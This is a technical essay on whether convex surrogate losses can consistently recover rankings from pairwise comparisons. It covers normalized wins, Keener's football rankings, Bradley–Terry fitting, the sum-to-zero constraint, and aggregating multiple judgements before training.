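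The full cycle with weights 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16 shows the mechanism of the proof more directly. The logistic minimizer there has s_1 − s_2 ≈ 1.16 and s_2 − s_3 ≈ 0.28, so it ranks the items 1, 2, 3. All three items tie at the cycle itself, so this order is acceptable there. But a tiny change in the comparison probabilities can make any of the six orders the only correct one. The logistic scores barely change and stay in the order 1, 2, 3, which is wrong whenever one of the other five orders is correct.

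### Why net wins escape

The linear loss from 2010 is convex and consistent for net wins, so some step of the proof must fail for that target. In a full cycle, item l wins with probability q_l and loses with the probability q_(l−1) of the preceding judgement. Its net wins are

w_l = q_l − q_(l−1).

All of these are zero only if the weights are equal. The earlier steps apply at that one point. The items tie, a small change in the weights can produce any order, and a consistent convex loss must have a minimizer at zero, as the linear loss does.

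The last step fails because it requires zero to remain a minimizer while one weight grows towards 1. Once the weights differ, the net wins differ too. With weights 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, the net wins are 0.38, −0.24 and −0.14. With the penalty r(t) = t²/2 and ν = 1, these net wins are also the scores that minimize the linear loss. As the weight on "1 beats 2" approaches 1, the minimizing scores approach (1, −1, 0), which minimize the loss for that judgement alone.

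The targets therefore differ in how they treat the number of judgements. Net wins add up judgements, so pairs that judges compare more often have more influence. In a full cycle, normalized wins cancel the weights completely. The expected surrogate loss is a sum weighted by how often each judgement occurs, and a convex loss on k sum-to-zero scores cannot undo that weighting.

### Keener's football rankings

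Cheng and Duchi take the idea for their target from Keener's 1993 work on American college football. About 100 teams played roughly 570 games in a season, so most pairs never met, and some teams had much harder schedules than others. Judging a team's record meant accounting for its opponents' strength, which depended on their own records.

Keener's first method, which he calls the direct method, handles this circularity as follows. Let a_ij be the credit team i earned against team j, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let n_i be the number of games team i played. If r_j is the strength of team j, then team i's score is

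(1/n_i) Σ_j a_ij r_j.

Keener requires each team's strength to be proportional to its score, so the vector of strengths r is an eigenvector of the matrix with entries a_ij/n_i. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a solution with positive strengths, unique up to scale, if the teams cannot be split into two groups where no team in the first ever beat a team in the second. One can find it by starting with equal strengths and repeatedly recomputing the scores. The first round gives each team's winning percentage, and later rounds give more credit for beating strong teams. *Ranking matters* (2025) applies the same method to the Champions League, the European club football competition, where each team now plays eight games before the knockout phase. A win counts 3, a draw 1 and a loss 0.

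Keener's method divides by the number of games the team itself played, whereas Cheng and Duchi's normalized wins divide by the opponent's losses. Cheng and Duchi also stop after the first round, although they write that similar negative results hold for later rounds and for the eigenvector. A full cycle still produces a tie despite these differences, because if every row of C adds up to 1, multiplying by C again leaves equal strengths equal.

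The change of divisor matters a great deal. In the running example, the winning percentages of answers 1, 2 and 3 are about 84%, 33% and 35%, so the first round of Keener's method gives the order 1, 3, 2. At a full cycle, the winning percentages tie only if all the weights are equal, so the impossibility proof breaks down at the same point as for net wins. If the scores need not sum to zero, there is even a simple convex loss for this target:

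φ(s, (i, j)) = (s_i − 1)² + s_j².

The loss pulls an item's score towards 1 when the item wins a comparison and towards 0 when it loses. The expected loss is smallest when each item's score equals the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, provided that each item is sometimes compared.

Keener's maximum likelihood method, the last of the four in his paper, fits the Bradley–Terry model, which is equivalent to minimizing the logistic loss when the data are wins and losses. The conflict in the running example is therefore between one of Keener's methods and a relative of another. His four methods also disagreed about the 1989 season, ranking Houston 15th, 1st, 3rd and 2nd. Keener concluded that there is no unique way to devise a ranking scheme and that fixing one undesirable feature of a method invariably produces another counterintuitive result. He also suggested minimizing the number of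 upsets (games whose loser ranks above the winner), which is the same as minimizing pairwise disagreement. The direct method left 102 upsets and maximum likelihood left 100.

### Are normalized wins a sensible target?

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes a "glory-seeker" fan who starts by supporting a randomly chosen team, then picks one of that team's defeats at random and switches to the team that won. An item's normalized wins, divided by k, are the probability that the fan supports it after one switch. If the fan keeps switching forever, the share of time spent supporting each team is that team's PageRank, the measure behind Google's original search algorithm, computed without the random jumps that Google added.

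Hamilton and co-authors question PageRank as a way to rank competitors because it counts a team's wins but not its losses. One of their examples has three teams, F, G and H. F wins two-thirds of its games against G and four-fifths of its games against H, and G wins two-thirds of its games against H. These rates fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with F strongest and H weakest. F and G play each other 15 times, but each plays H 90 times.

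| Team | Wins over F | Wins over G | Wins over H | Normalized wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | – | 10 | 72 | 0.80 |
| G | 5 | – | 60 | 0.67 |
| H | 18 | 30 | – | 1.53 |

Hamilton and colleagues find that PageRank and normalized wins both put H first. H loses most of its games but plays so many that most of both other teams' losses are to H. The logistic loss, though inconsistent, gives the order almost anyone would want, which is F, G, H. The problem here is with the target.

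Problems also arise when the schedule is even. In another of their examples, five teams each play each other once. The team whose letter comes earlier in the alphabet wins each game, except that E beats A. The normalized wins are 1.83 for A, 1.17 for B, 0.67 for C, 0.33 for D and 1 for E. So E, with one win and three losses, ranks above C, with two wins and two losses, because E's only win was the only game A lost.

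Dividing each team's PageRank rating by its number of losses gives a corrected rating. When the data fit the Bradley–Terry model, this recovers the model's ratings exactly, however uneven the schedule. Hamilton and colleagues cite Slutzki and Volij, who argue that the corrected version suits sports tournaments, while the uncorrected one suits citation networks, where a citation counts as a win for the cited journal. Judgements about which of two answers is better are more like games than citations. The corrected ratings don't tie at a full cycle with unequal weights, so the proof of Proposition 1 does not cover them.

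The proof also applies to a more attractive target than normalized wins, so it matters despite these examples. This target is item i's average win rate over its opponents, where the win rate against each opponent is the share of their comparisons that i wins. It is the version of the Borda count that Duchi and colleagues discuss, and it gives every pair equal weight, however often judges compare it. It ranks the three teams in the order F, G, H, and in the five-team example it ranks the teams by their number of wins.

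Cheng and Duchi do not discuss this target, but their proof carries over with small changes. In a full cycle of three items, each item always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so every average win rate is 1/2, whatever the weights. Now lower the rate at which item l beats the next item from 1 to 1 − x_l, for small x_l. This takes x_l from item l's total and adds it to the next item's. The change in item l's total is

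x_(l−1) − x_l,

and a suitable choice of the x's can make these changes follow any order. A consistent convex loss on sum-to-zero scores would therefore again have a minimizer at zero for every full cycle, and letting one weight approach 1 leads to the same contradiction. With more than three items, some pairs never meet in a full cycle. One can let judges compare those pairs rarely and with even results, which keeps all the items tied, and then let the frequency of these comparisons go to zero.

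The impossibility arises because the target removes the effect of how often judges compare each pair, while the loss is computed from one judgement at a time, without these frequencies. It does not depend on the peculiar way in which normalized wins reward a victory over a rarely beaten item. If the frequencies are known, for example because the people collecting the data chose which pairs to show, weighting each judgement by one over its pair's frequency solves the problem for average win rates. Every pair then has the same total weight, so net wins give the same order as average win rates, and the linear loss recovers that order.

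## What the sum-to-zero restriction does in the proof

Proposition 1 covers only score vectors that sum to zero. Cheng and Duchi call this "a minor restriction", since a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. But the 2012 theorem for pairwise disagreement doesn't assume it, and in multiclass classification the same restriction can determine whether a convex loss is consistent. So the impossibility for normalized wins might come from the restriction rather than from convexity.

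### When a common shift matters

The logistic and hinge losses depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score changes neither the loss nor the ranking. For such losses, we can require the scores to sum to zero without loss of generality, because subtracting the mean from any score vector satisfies the restriction.

Other losses depend on the overall level of the scores. One is the loss for winning percentages, which is (s_i − 1)² + s_j² for the judgement "i beats j". In the running example, its minimizer is about (0.84, 0.33, 0.35), which gives the correct order by winning percentage, 1, 3, 2. If the scores must sum to zero, the minimizer becomes about (0.35, −0.02, −0.34), and the order changes to 1, 2, 3. The restriction lowers all three scores, but it lowers answer 3's score the most. Answer 3 appears in only 46% of the judgements, against 90% for answer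 2, so lowering its score by a given amount adds less to the expected loss.

The linear loss from 2010 also depends on the level of the scores, because it penalizes large ones. The restriction never changes the resulting order of the items, though, because it only adds the same constant to every item's net wins in the equation that determines the scores.

An unrestricted score vector is a sum-to-zero vector with the same constant c added to every score. Without the restriction, training also adjusts c, and the best value of c can depend on the comparison probabilities.

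### Keeping the minimizers finite

The first role of the sum-to-zero restriction is to make the expected surrogate loss coercive when the data contain a full cycle. A coercive function grows without bound whenever its argument does, in any direction, and a continuous coercive function always has a minimizer. The proof of Proposition 1 follows minimizers as the data approach a full cycle, so it needs them to exist and stay bounded.

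The proof begins with a single judgement, "i beats j". Cheng and Duchi cite results on binary classification to show that a consistent convex loss for this judgement must grow without bound as s_j − s_i does. The claim follows from convexity, but the binary classification results don't apply directly, because two items compared only with each other tie under normalized wins whenever each sometimes wins.

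If "i beats j" is the only possible judgement, i must rank above j. Let m be the infimum of φ(s, (i, j)). By consistency there is a δ > 0 such that the loss is at least m + δ whenever s_i ≤ s_j. Choose a vector u with loss at most m + δ/2. It must have u_i > u_j, by some gap g. Now take any s with s_j − s_i = D > 0. The segment from u to s crosses a point where items i and j tie, a fraction g/(g + D) of the way along. The loss there is at least m + δ, and convexity then gives

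φ(s, (i, j)) ≥ m + δ + δD/(2g).

The loss therefore grows at least linearly in D.

Suppose every judgement in a full cycle has positive probability. If a sum-to-zero vector grows without bound, so does the gap between its highest and lowest scores. Following the cycle from the lowest item to the highest takes at most k − 1 steps, so some step raises the score by at least the gap divided by k − 1. At that step the judgement is "l beats l + 1" but the scores put l + 1 far above l, so the loss for that judgement is large.

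After adding a constant to make φ non-negative, the expected loss is a sum of non-negative terms and is at least as large as its largest term, so it grows too. Cheng and Duchi's paper has "min" here, but the argument needs "max" because the smallest term need not grow. For example, with the hinge loss and scores (t, 0, −t), the judgements "1 beats 2" and "2 beats 3" have zero loss once t reaches 1, while "3 beats 1" has loss 1 + 2t.

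Without the restriction, coercivity can fail along vectors of the form (c, c, …, c). These vectors grow with c, but the differences between their entries stay at zero, so the logistic loss stays constant.

### Ford's condition for the Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians met the same problem when fitting the Bradley–Terry model. In 1957 Ford gave a condition for the maximum likelihood scores to exist and be unique up to a common shift. For every split of the items into two non-empty groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, restates this condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to the loser. Every item must be reachable from every other by following arrows.

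If the two groups never meet, the data give no basis for comparing them. If one group wins every comparison between them, raising all its scores keeps increasing the likelihood. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes the simplest case, in which an undefeated item gets an infinite score. Hunter's data had the opposite problem, because four of the 87 drivers in the 2002 NASCAR season finished last in every race they entered. Hunter removed them before fitting a version of the model for races with many competitors.

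A full cycle satisfies Ford's condition with only k kinds of judgement, the fewest possible. Cyclic preferences therefore violate the Bradley–Terry model but guarantee that its fitted scores are finite. Hunter's proof that the condition is sufficient resembles the coercivity argument above. As the scores spread further apart, some low-scoring item has beaten a much higher-scoring one, and that comparison alone drives the log-likelihood to minus infinity. The coercivity argument also works for any data that satisfy Ford's condition, because it uses only a path of judgements from the lowest-scoring item to the highest.

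For the Bradley–Terry model, making the scores sum to zero is only one way to remove the common shift. Another common choice is to fix one item's score at zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show that under Ford's condition the fitted scores exist and are unique for any constraint Σ α_i s_i = 0 whose coefficients α_i do not add up to zero. They recommend the sum-to-zero constraint because it gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores in large samples.

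Proposition 1 also holds under all these constraints. Subtracting an allowed vector's mean from each of its entries gives a sum-to-zero vector with the same order, and each sum-to-zero vector comes from exactly one allowed vector. This change of variables is linear, so a convex loss stays convex.

### Making the tie a single point

The restriction serves a second purpose near the end of the proof, where one weight in the cycle grows towards 1 and the tied minimizer must stay fixed. The zero vector is the only tied vector whose scores sum to zero, so it is a minimizer whatever the weights are.

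Without the restriction, the tied vectors are all those of the form (c, c, …, c), and the best c may depend on the weights. Losses that depend only on score differences have the same value at every tied vector, so Proposition 1 covers them even without the restriction. Only a loss that also depends on the overall level of the scores could be an exception.

### How the restriction rescues a classification loss

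In multiclass classification, the restriction can turn a useless convex loss into a consistent one. The model scores each of k classes and predicts the one with the highest score, which should be the most probable class. The standard example is Lee, Lin and Wahba's support vector machine (2004). The usual method at the time trained a separate classifier for each class against the rest, which could leave some classes almost never predicted. Wahba recalls in *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment* (2013) that the three were discussing how to handle all the classes in one optimization problem when one of them suggested a sum-to-zero constraint.

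In the scaling of Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, the loss when the true class is y is

Σ max(1 + s_j, 0), summed over the classes j other than y.

The loss penalizes scores above −1 for the wrong classes and does not depend on the score of the right class. Without the sum-to-zero restriction, training can reach zero loss by setting every score to −1, whatever the true classes are. The scores (−3, −2, −1) also give zero loss, and they always predict class 3.

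With the restriction, pushing the wrong classes down forces the right one up. Write P_j for the probability of class j and a_j for max(1 + s_j, 0). The expected loss is

Σ (1 − P_j) a_j.

Since a_j is at least 1 + s_j and the scores sum to zero, the a_j add up to at least k. The expected loss is smallest when this total is exactly k and falls entirely on the most probable class, which gives that class a score of k − 1 and the others −1. With class probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the minimum is 1.5, at (2, −1, −1). If another class scores at least as high as class 1, at least half the total falls on classes other than class 1, and the expected loss is at least 1.8. The loss is therefore consistent under the restriction.

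The restriction does not rescue every loss of this form. Replace max(1 + s_j, 0) by g(−s_j) for some other convex g. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, proved that the loss is consistent if g is differentiable at every t ≤ 0 and has a negative slope at zero. The hinge loss qualifies because its only kink is at t = 1. Tewari and Bartlett give a loss that is consistent with two classes but not with three:

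g(t) = max(1 − 2t, 2 − t, 0),

which has a kink at t = −1. If the class probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, for example, its only minimizer is (1, 1, −2), which ties the first two classes.

Tewari and Bartlett also consider the loss e^(−s_y), which depends only on the right class's score and decreases as that score rises. Under the restriction, it orders the classes correctly if all of them have positive probability, because the minimizing scores are the log-probabilities plus a constant. But if there are three classes and the third never occurs, the third score can fall without limit without increasing the expected loss. The other two scores can then both rise until the expected loss approaches zero, regardless of which one is higher, so the loss is inconsistent. *New multicategory boosting algorithms based on multicategory Fisher-consistent losses* (2009) nevertheless counts the exponential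 loss as Fisher-consistent, under a definition that concerns exact minimizers, which exist for this loss only when every class has positive probability.

In Lee, Lin and Wahba's method, the sum-to-zero restriction removes uninformative minimizers. In ranking, it could conceivably remove the minimizers that a consistent loss would need instead.

### Ranking without the restriction

The jumps in normalized wins rule out every surrogate loss, convex or not, with or without the sum-to-zero restriction. But they occur only where some item never loses, which leaves open whether an unrestricted convex loss could be consistent wherever every item sometimes loses. Cheng and Duchi do not discuss this question. The argument below does not come from a published source, so it includes every step.

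Let φ be convex in k unrestricted scores. φ is bounded below, so we can add a constant to make it non-negative. Suppose φ is consistent for normalized wins on every distribution where each item sometimes loses. Without the sum-to-zero restriction, the expected loss may not have a minimizer, so we use near-minimizers.

First, at every full cycle p and for every δ > 0, some tied vector (c, c, …, c) has an expected loss within δ of the infimum. To see this, choose any order of the items. The repaired construction from the proof of Proposition 1 produces this order by mixing a little of another distribution r into the cycle:

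p′ = (1 − ε) p + ε r.

Every item still sometimes loses under p′, so by consistency any s close enough to the infimum there follows the chosen order. Because φ is non-negative,

R_φ(s | p) ≤ R_φ(s | p′) / (1 − ε).

As ε goes to zero, the expected loss of any fixed vector at p′ approaches its expected loss at p, so any amount by which the infimum at p′ exceeds the infimum at p also goes to zero. For small ε, the expected loss of s at the cycle is therefore within δ of the infimum there.

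The near-minimizers at the cycle thus include a vector in each of the k! orders. Subtracting each vector's mean makes its scores sum to zero. By the same geometric lemma as before, some weighted average of these sum-to-zero vectors is zero. The same weighted average of the original vectors therefore has equal scores, and by convexity it is also within δ of the infimum.

Next, let the weight q_1 on "1 beats 2" approach 1. For each set of weights, take such a tied vector, with level c. For any fixed s,

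q_1 φ((c, …, c), (1, 2)) ≤ R_φ((c, …, c) | p) ≤ R_φ(s | p) + δ.

The right side approaches φ(s, (1, 2)) + δ. We can choose s to bring φ(s, (1, 2)) as close as we like to its infimum, and we can make δ as small as we like. Tied vectors therefore come arbitrarily close to the infimum of φ for the single judgement "1 beats 2".

This is a contradiction if φ is also consistent when "1 beats 2" is the only possible judgement. In that case, with three items, the normalized wins are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and a tie counts as an error.

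This contradiction adds little by itself, because with only one possible judgement, only one item ever loses, and the jumps already rule out consistency in that case. It also doesn't automatically extend to other distributions, because the level c can change with the weights, and the best level for "1 beats 2" may differ from the best level for "2 beats 3". For a general loss, there may therefore be no tied vector that is good for all judgements at once, as the zero vector is under the restriction, so the argument doesn't settle the case where every item sometimes loses.

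It does settle that case for losses that treat all items alike, which means that renumbering the items in both the scores and the judgement leaves the loss unchanged. All the ranking losses discussed so far have this property when every judgement counts equally. The loss of a tied vector and the infimum are then both the same for every judgement. So a tied vector within δ of the infimum for "1 beats 2" is also within δ of the infimum for every other judgement and for any mixture of judgements. This includes the running example, where every answer sometimes loses and a tie is wrong. No convex loss that treats all items alike is therefore consistent for normalized wins, even if we consider only distributions where every item sometimes loses, and removing the sum-to-zero restriction does not help. The same argument applies to average win rates.

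Losses that treat items differently remain an open case. Averaging such a loss over all renumberings of the items produces a convex loss that treats them alike, but the average may no longer be consistent.

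## Combining several comparisons before fitting

The impossibility theorems cover losses applied to one judgement at a time, for which the expected loss is an average weighted by the probabilities of the judgements. Label aggregation instead combines m judgements about the same prompt into one training target and applies a convex loss to that target. The expected loss is then a polynomial of degree m in the comparison probabilities, so the theorems' proofs no longer apply.

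Duchi and colleagues proposed this approach for ranking in 2013. *Ranking, Aggregation, and You* (Mackey, 2014) lists three requirements for a ranking procedure: it should run in polynomial time, recover the true preferences from enough data, and use the partial preferences that people readily give.

One of their examples targets pairwise disagreement. Let a_ij be the share of the m judgements that say "i beats j". The loss keeps only the majority side of each pair:

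φ(s, a) = Σ max(a_ij − a_ji, 0) · g(s_i − s_j), summed over ordered pairs.

With m = 1, this is the pairwise loss that was shown to be inconsistent in 2010. With larger m, opposing judgements cancel before the convex function g is applied. Suppose that g never increases and has a negative slope at zero, and that the majority preferences contain no cycle. As m grows, the weights approach the true leads. If the scores follow every majority, spreading them further apart then moves all the terms towards their lowest values. If the scores contradict or tie any majority, at least one term stays at g(0) or above. The loss is therefore consistent in the limit for all such distributions.

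In the 2010 logistic example, 26% of judgements favoured 1 over 3 and 25% favoured 3 over 1. After cancellation, that pair has a weight of only 0.01 and no longer pushes item 2 below item 3. The logistic loss gives the right order once judgements are combined in groups of about 20. Cycles remain a problem. In the 2012 counterexample for single comparisons, the logistic version of this loss still ranks the items 3, 2, 1, even with unlimited judgements.

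### The U-statistic method

Suppose that n_q of the n judgements in a dataset concern prompt q. One could combine all n_q into a single target, but proving convergence would then require detailed knowledge of the loss and the combining rule. Splitting them into separate groups of m would make the result depend on the order of the data. Duchi and colleagues instead average over every possible group of m judgements:

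R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ_q n_q × (average of φ(f(q), A(Y_1, …, Y_m)) over all groups of m judgements about q).

Here A is the combining rule. Statisticians call an average over all groups of a fixed size a U-statistic. If a prompt has fewer than m judgements, they form a single group.

The judgements for a prompt with 100 of them can form about 17 trillion groups of ten, but training doesn't have to use every group. Each step of stochastic gradient descent picks a prompt with probability n_q/n, picks a random group of its judgements, and updates the model. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of groups.

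The consistency theorem is a uniform law of large numbers. As n grows, the largest gap between R̂(f) and the limiting surrogate risk over all scoring functions f in the class converges to zero in probability. The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate as the scoring function changes, that finitely many functions approximate the class to any given accuracy, and that rare prompts are rare enough. In general, m must grow so that the combined target approaches its limit, but not too fast, because larger groups overlap more and their average becomes noisier. For a fixed class of functions, m can grow at any rate slower than √n. For linear functions of d features, m√(d/n) must go to zero.

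If the surrogate is Fisher-consistent for the limiting target and the class of functions is rich enough, minimizing R̂ leads to the lowest possible task loss. The rule A determines the target. Duchi and colleagues discuss rules that average log-odds, compute Borda counts or take an eigenvector of a matrix of preference ratios. They leave the statistician to decide whether the resulting scores reflect the judges' opinions.

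### The web-ranking experiment

Duchi and colleagues tested the method on data from Microsoft's Bing search engine, which cover 10,000 searches with about 100 results each and include a relevance score and 136 features for every result. They simulated each comparison by choosing a search and two of its results at random, then drawing the winner from a Bradley–Terry model that used the relevance scores as its parameters. The combining rule scored each result by its average log-odds of beating the others. On these data, that average converges to the result's relevance minus the mean relevance of the other results.

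The test metric was normalized DCG, which divides DCG by its highest possible value for the search. A linear model was trained either by least squares on transformed combined scores or by the logistic loss on single comparisons. The sample sizes were 200,000, 400,000, 800,000 and 1.6 million comparisons, and each experiment was run 50 times.

The logistic loss did better than least squares when m was small. As m grew, least squares overtook it, and the advantage widened with more data. At very large m, the improvement levelled off and the results varied more between runs, but least squares still did significantly better.

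The logistic loss's disadvantage must come from the linear model or the finite sample, not from Fisher inconsistency. The data follow the Bradley–Terry model, so with an unrestricted scoring function the logistic loss would recover the order by relevance, which is also the best order for normalized DCG. Least squares fits the quantities that count toward normalized DCG, while the logistic loss fits differences between all pairs of results, and a limited model can't do both equally well.

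### Normalized wins from k comparisons

Cheng and Duchi's Proposition 2 concerns normalized wins, the target that no convex loss recovers from single comparisons. Take m ≥ k independent judgements about one instance. Let m_ij be the number that say "i beats j", and m_j the number that j loses. If every item loses at least once, the training target for item i is

t_i = Σ_j m_ij / m_j,

its observed share of each opponent's losses, summed over opponents. The loss is Σ_i (s_i − t_i)². If some item never loses in the sample, Cheng and Duchi set the loss to zero for all scores, which amounts to discarding the instance.

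The target is unbiased. Fix which item loses each judgement. When j loses, the winner is i with probability C_ij, independently of the other judgements. Item i therefore wins m_j C_ij of j's losses on average, so m_ij/m_j has mean C_ij. This holds for every set of positive loss counts, and hence also on average over all usable samples. Summing over j, the mean of t_i is item i's normalized wins, c_i. The expected loss is then

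(probability that the sample is usable) × (Σ_i (s_i − c_i)² + a constant).

The surrogate loss has its only minimum at s = c, and scores close enough to c put all items with different normalized wins in the right order.

The running example shows this with m = 3. A usable sample contains exactly one loss for each answer. Answer 1 always loses to 3, and answer 3 always loses to 2. Answer 2 loses to 1 with probability 0.9, which gives the target (1, 1, 1). It loses to 3 with probability 0.1, which gives the target (0, 1, 2). The mean target is (0.9, 1.0, 1.1), which equals the normalized wins.

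Proposition 2 holds only if every item loses with positive probability, a condition Cheng and Duchi don't state. If one item never loses, no sample is usable, the loss is always zero, and every score vector minimizes it, including those in the wrong order. Changing the loss can't remove this condition for any fixed m, because the probability of each possible sample changes continuously with p, so the earlier argument about jumps in normalized wins still applies.

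Proposition 1 remains true under the same condition, so comparing the two results is fair. Its original proof shows that minimizers stay bounded by using a distribution with only one possible judgement, where most items never lose. The near-minimizer argument for unrestricted scores does not need that step, and every item sometimes loses in all the distributions it uses near a full cycle. When scores sum to zero, the same argument shows that equal scores minimize the loss for the running example, where every answer sometimes loses and a tie is wrong.

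The sum-to-zero restriction doesn't explain the contrast either. The targets t_i always add up to k, so subtracting 1 from each gives an equivalent loss on scores that sum to zero.

At a full cycle, equal scores also minimize Proposition 2's loss, because every usable sample has the target (1, …, 1). The impossibility proof fails only at its last step. As the weight on "1 beats 2" approaches 1, nearly every sample is that judgement repeated m times. Such a sample is unusable and its loss is zero for all scores, so it doesn't matter that equal scores minimize it.

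Cheng and Duchi ask whether more elaborate versions of the target, which use powers of the matrix C, require more judgements. The second power doesn't, because each of its entries is a sum of products C_ij C_jl that involve the losses of two different items, j and l. Given the loss counts, the observed shares for different losers are independent, so the product of the observed shares is also unbiased. The third power contains products that use the same item's losses twice, which biases the simple estimate. An unbiased estimate is still possible if every item loses at least twice, which takes at least 2k judgements.

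### How many samples are usable

The minimum of k judgements is rarely practical. With m = k, every item has to lose exactly once. If all items are equally likely to lose, the probability of this is k!/k^k, which is 22% for three items and 0.04% for ten. For larger m, inclusion–exclusion gives

Σ_r (−1)^r · (k choose r) · (1 − r/k)^m, summed over r from 0 to k.

| Items | m = k | m = 2k | m = 3k | m = 5k |
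|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 74% | 92% | 99% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 52% | 83% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 21% | 63% | 95% |

With ten items, if we collect ten judgements per instance, we need about 27,600 judgements for each usable instance. This number is lowest, at about 46, when we collect 35 judgements per instance.

The share of usable samples is highest when all items are equally likely to lose. In the running example, answer 1 loses a tenth of the judgements, and only 11% of samples of three judgements are usable, compared with 88% of samples of 20. Training also gives less weight to instances where some item rarely loses. This weighting is harmless if the scoring function is unrestricted, but a limited model will fit those instances less closely.

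### The majority-vote theorem

Cheng and Duchi also prove a more general result, in which a vote combines the labels. Predictions and labels come from the same set of N possibilities, and the vote selects the possibility with the lowest total task loss against an instance's m labels. When the task loss counts errors, this is the most common label.

The theorem asks little of the surrogate loss, which need not be convex or consistent. It must only be identifying. This means that each label y has a training target a_y and an output s_y that decodes to y, with two properties:

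- On target a_y, any output that decodes to a different label has a loss at least c_1 above that of s_y.
- On every other target, the loss of s_y is at most c_2 above the minimum.

The binary hinge loss satisfies this with c_1 = 1 and c_2 = 2.

Consider one instance with a single best prediction, and let Δ be the smallest increase in expected task loss from choosing any other. With task losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its mean, shows that the vote misses the best prediction with probability at most

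2N e^(−mΔ²/2).

When the vote is right, a wrong prediction costs at least c_1 in surrogate loss. When it is wrong, the wrong prediction saves at most c_2. The excess surrogate loss of a wrong prediction is therefore at least

c_1 − (c_1 + c_2) × (probability that the vote is wrong),

which is positive once m is large enough.

To extend this to many instances, the theorem uses a noise exponent α between 0 and 1. It assumes that the probability of a wrong prediction is at most C(R(f) − inf R)^α for some constant C. With α = 0 this is no restriction, while α = 1 means that Δ stays above some positive number on all instances. The conclusion is that

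R(f) − inf R ≤ (16/c_1) × (excess surrogate loss)

whenever the left side exceeds an error threshold. For two labels the threshold is

[(32C²/m) · log(8(c_1 + c_2)/c_1)]^(1/(2(1 − α))).

With α = 0, the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With three or more labels, the threshold given by the explicit formula shrinks only if α is positive. If α = 1, the threshold disappears once m exceeds a constant times log N.

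The hinge loss from binary classification fails whenever the majority is smaller than two-thirds. Taking a majority vote among five judges turns a 60% majority into a 68% majority, which is above this threshold. Raising a 51% majority above the threshold takes about 465 judges, and for any fixed number of judges, some majorities are too close to 50% to reach it.

For ranking, the theorem covers pairwise disagreement when each judge gives a full ranking. Then N = k!, and log N grows like k log k. But taking the vote means finding the ranking that disagrees least with the m rankings, so the NP-hard problem moves from training to the combining rule. The theorem doesn't cover the normalized-wins loss, because that loss is not an average over individual judgements.

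Combining comparisons before fitting also fails when several predictions tie for best. Suppose equal shares of the judges state the rankings 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. All three minimize pairwise disagreement, and each is equally likely to win the vote, however large m is. If training assigns the scores 3, 2 and 1 to the items in the winning order and fits them by least squares, the minimizer gives every item the same score. Score vectors arbitrarily close to it sort the items as 3, 2, 1, which is not a best order. Cheng and Duchi's statement that the surrogate becomes consistent as m grows therefore requires a unique best prediction on almost every instance.

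The bounds are very conservative. If each label is right 60% of the time and training uses the hinge loss, the theorem requires about 2,540 labels per instance. An exact calculation shows that with 23 labels, the vote is already accurate enough that every wrong prediction has an excess surrogate loss of at least c_1/2.

Cheng and Duchi plot their bound for the truncated quadratic loss, max(1 − t, 0)², with m from 2^16 (65,536) to 2^32 (about 4.3 billion). Without aggregation, an excess error of ε guarantees an excess surrogate loss of at least ε². With aggregation, the guarantee is

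(1/16) · max(ε − √(32 log 40 / m), 0).

At m = 65,536, this bound is zero for excess errors below 4.2% and weaker than ε² for all larger ones. It is stronger than ε² for some excess errors only when m exceeds about 480,000. Even with unlimited labels, it is stronger only for excess errors below 1/16. The theorem shows that voting can repair a wide range of losses, but it helps little in choosing m.

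### Repeated labels or new instances

Each repeated judgement uses budget that could have gone to a new instance. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for finding the better of two binary classifiers, collecting one label per test example is the best use of a large enough label budget.

If each label is correct with probability q > 1/2, the better classifier's expected lead per test example is proportional to 2q − 1. A majority vote among three labels multiplies this lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Labelling three times as many examples once each instead improves the ratio of lead to random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. This comparison only gives the intuition; the full proof uses sharper estimates of the probability of picking the wrong classifier. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of parameters for smaller budgets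 and found one label per example best in all of them. They make exceptions for cases where unlabelled examples are expensive, the exact error rate matters, or label errors favour the worse classifier.

Their theorem is about evaluating existing classifiers. For training, the argument against combining labels is that a vote discards information. Votes of 6–4 and 10–0 produce the same label, although they imply very different probabilities. Dorner and Hardt report that Cheng, Asi and Duchi found in 2022 that maximum likelihood on the separate labels beats majority voting if the model is well specified, meaning it can represent the true label probabilities. If the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood can fail, while voting is more robust.

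Experiments have given conflicting results on whether to use a training budget to relabel old examples or add new ones. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled noise to the labels of handwritten digit images and found that relabelling became more valuable, relative to adding examples, as the noise increased. Dorner and Hardt cite similar results for some decision trees with very noisy labels, but the opposite result for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise.

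Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*, ask a different question: if each instance already has several kinds of yes-or-no label, such as relevance and clicks, should training combine the labels or the losses? The aim is to rank positive instances above negative ones. Let η_l(x) be the probability that label l is positive for instance x, and π_l its overall frequency. Adding up the labels, and weighting each misordered pair by the difference between its totals, gives a best ranking by Σ η_l(x). Giving the separate ranking losses equal weight leads instead to a ranking by

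Σ η_l(x) / (π_l(1 − π_l)).

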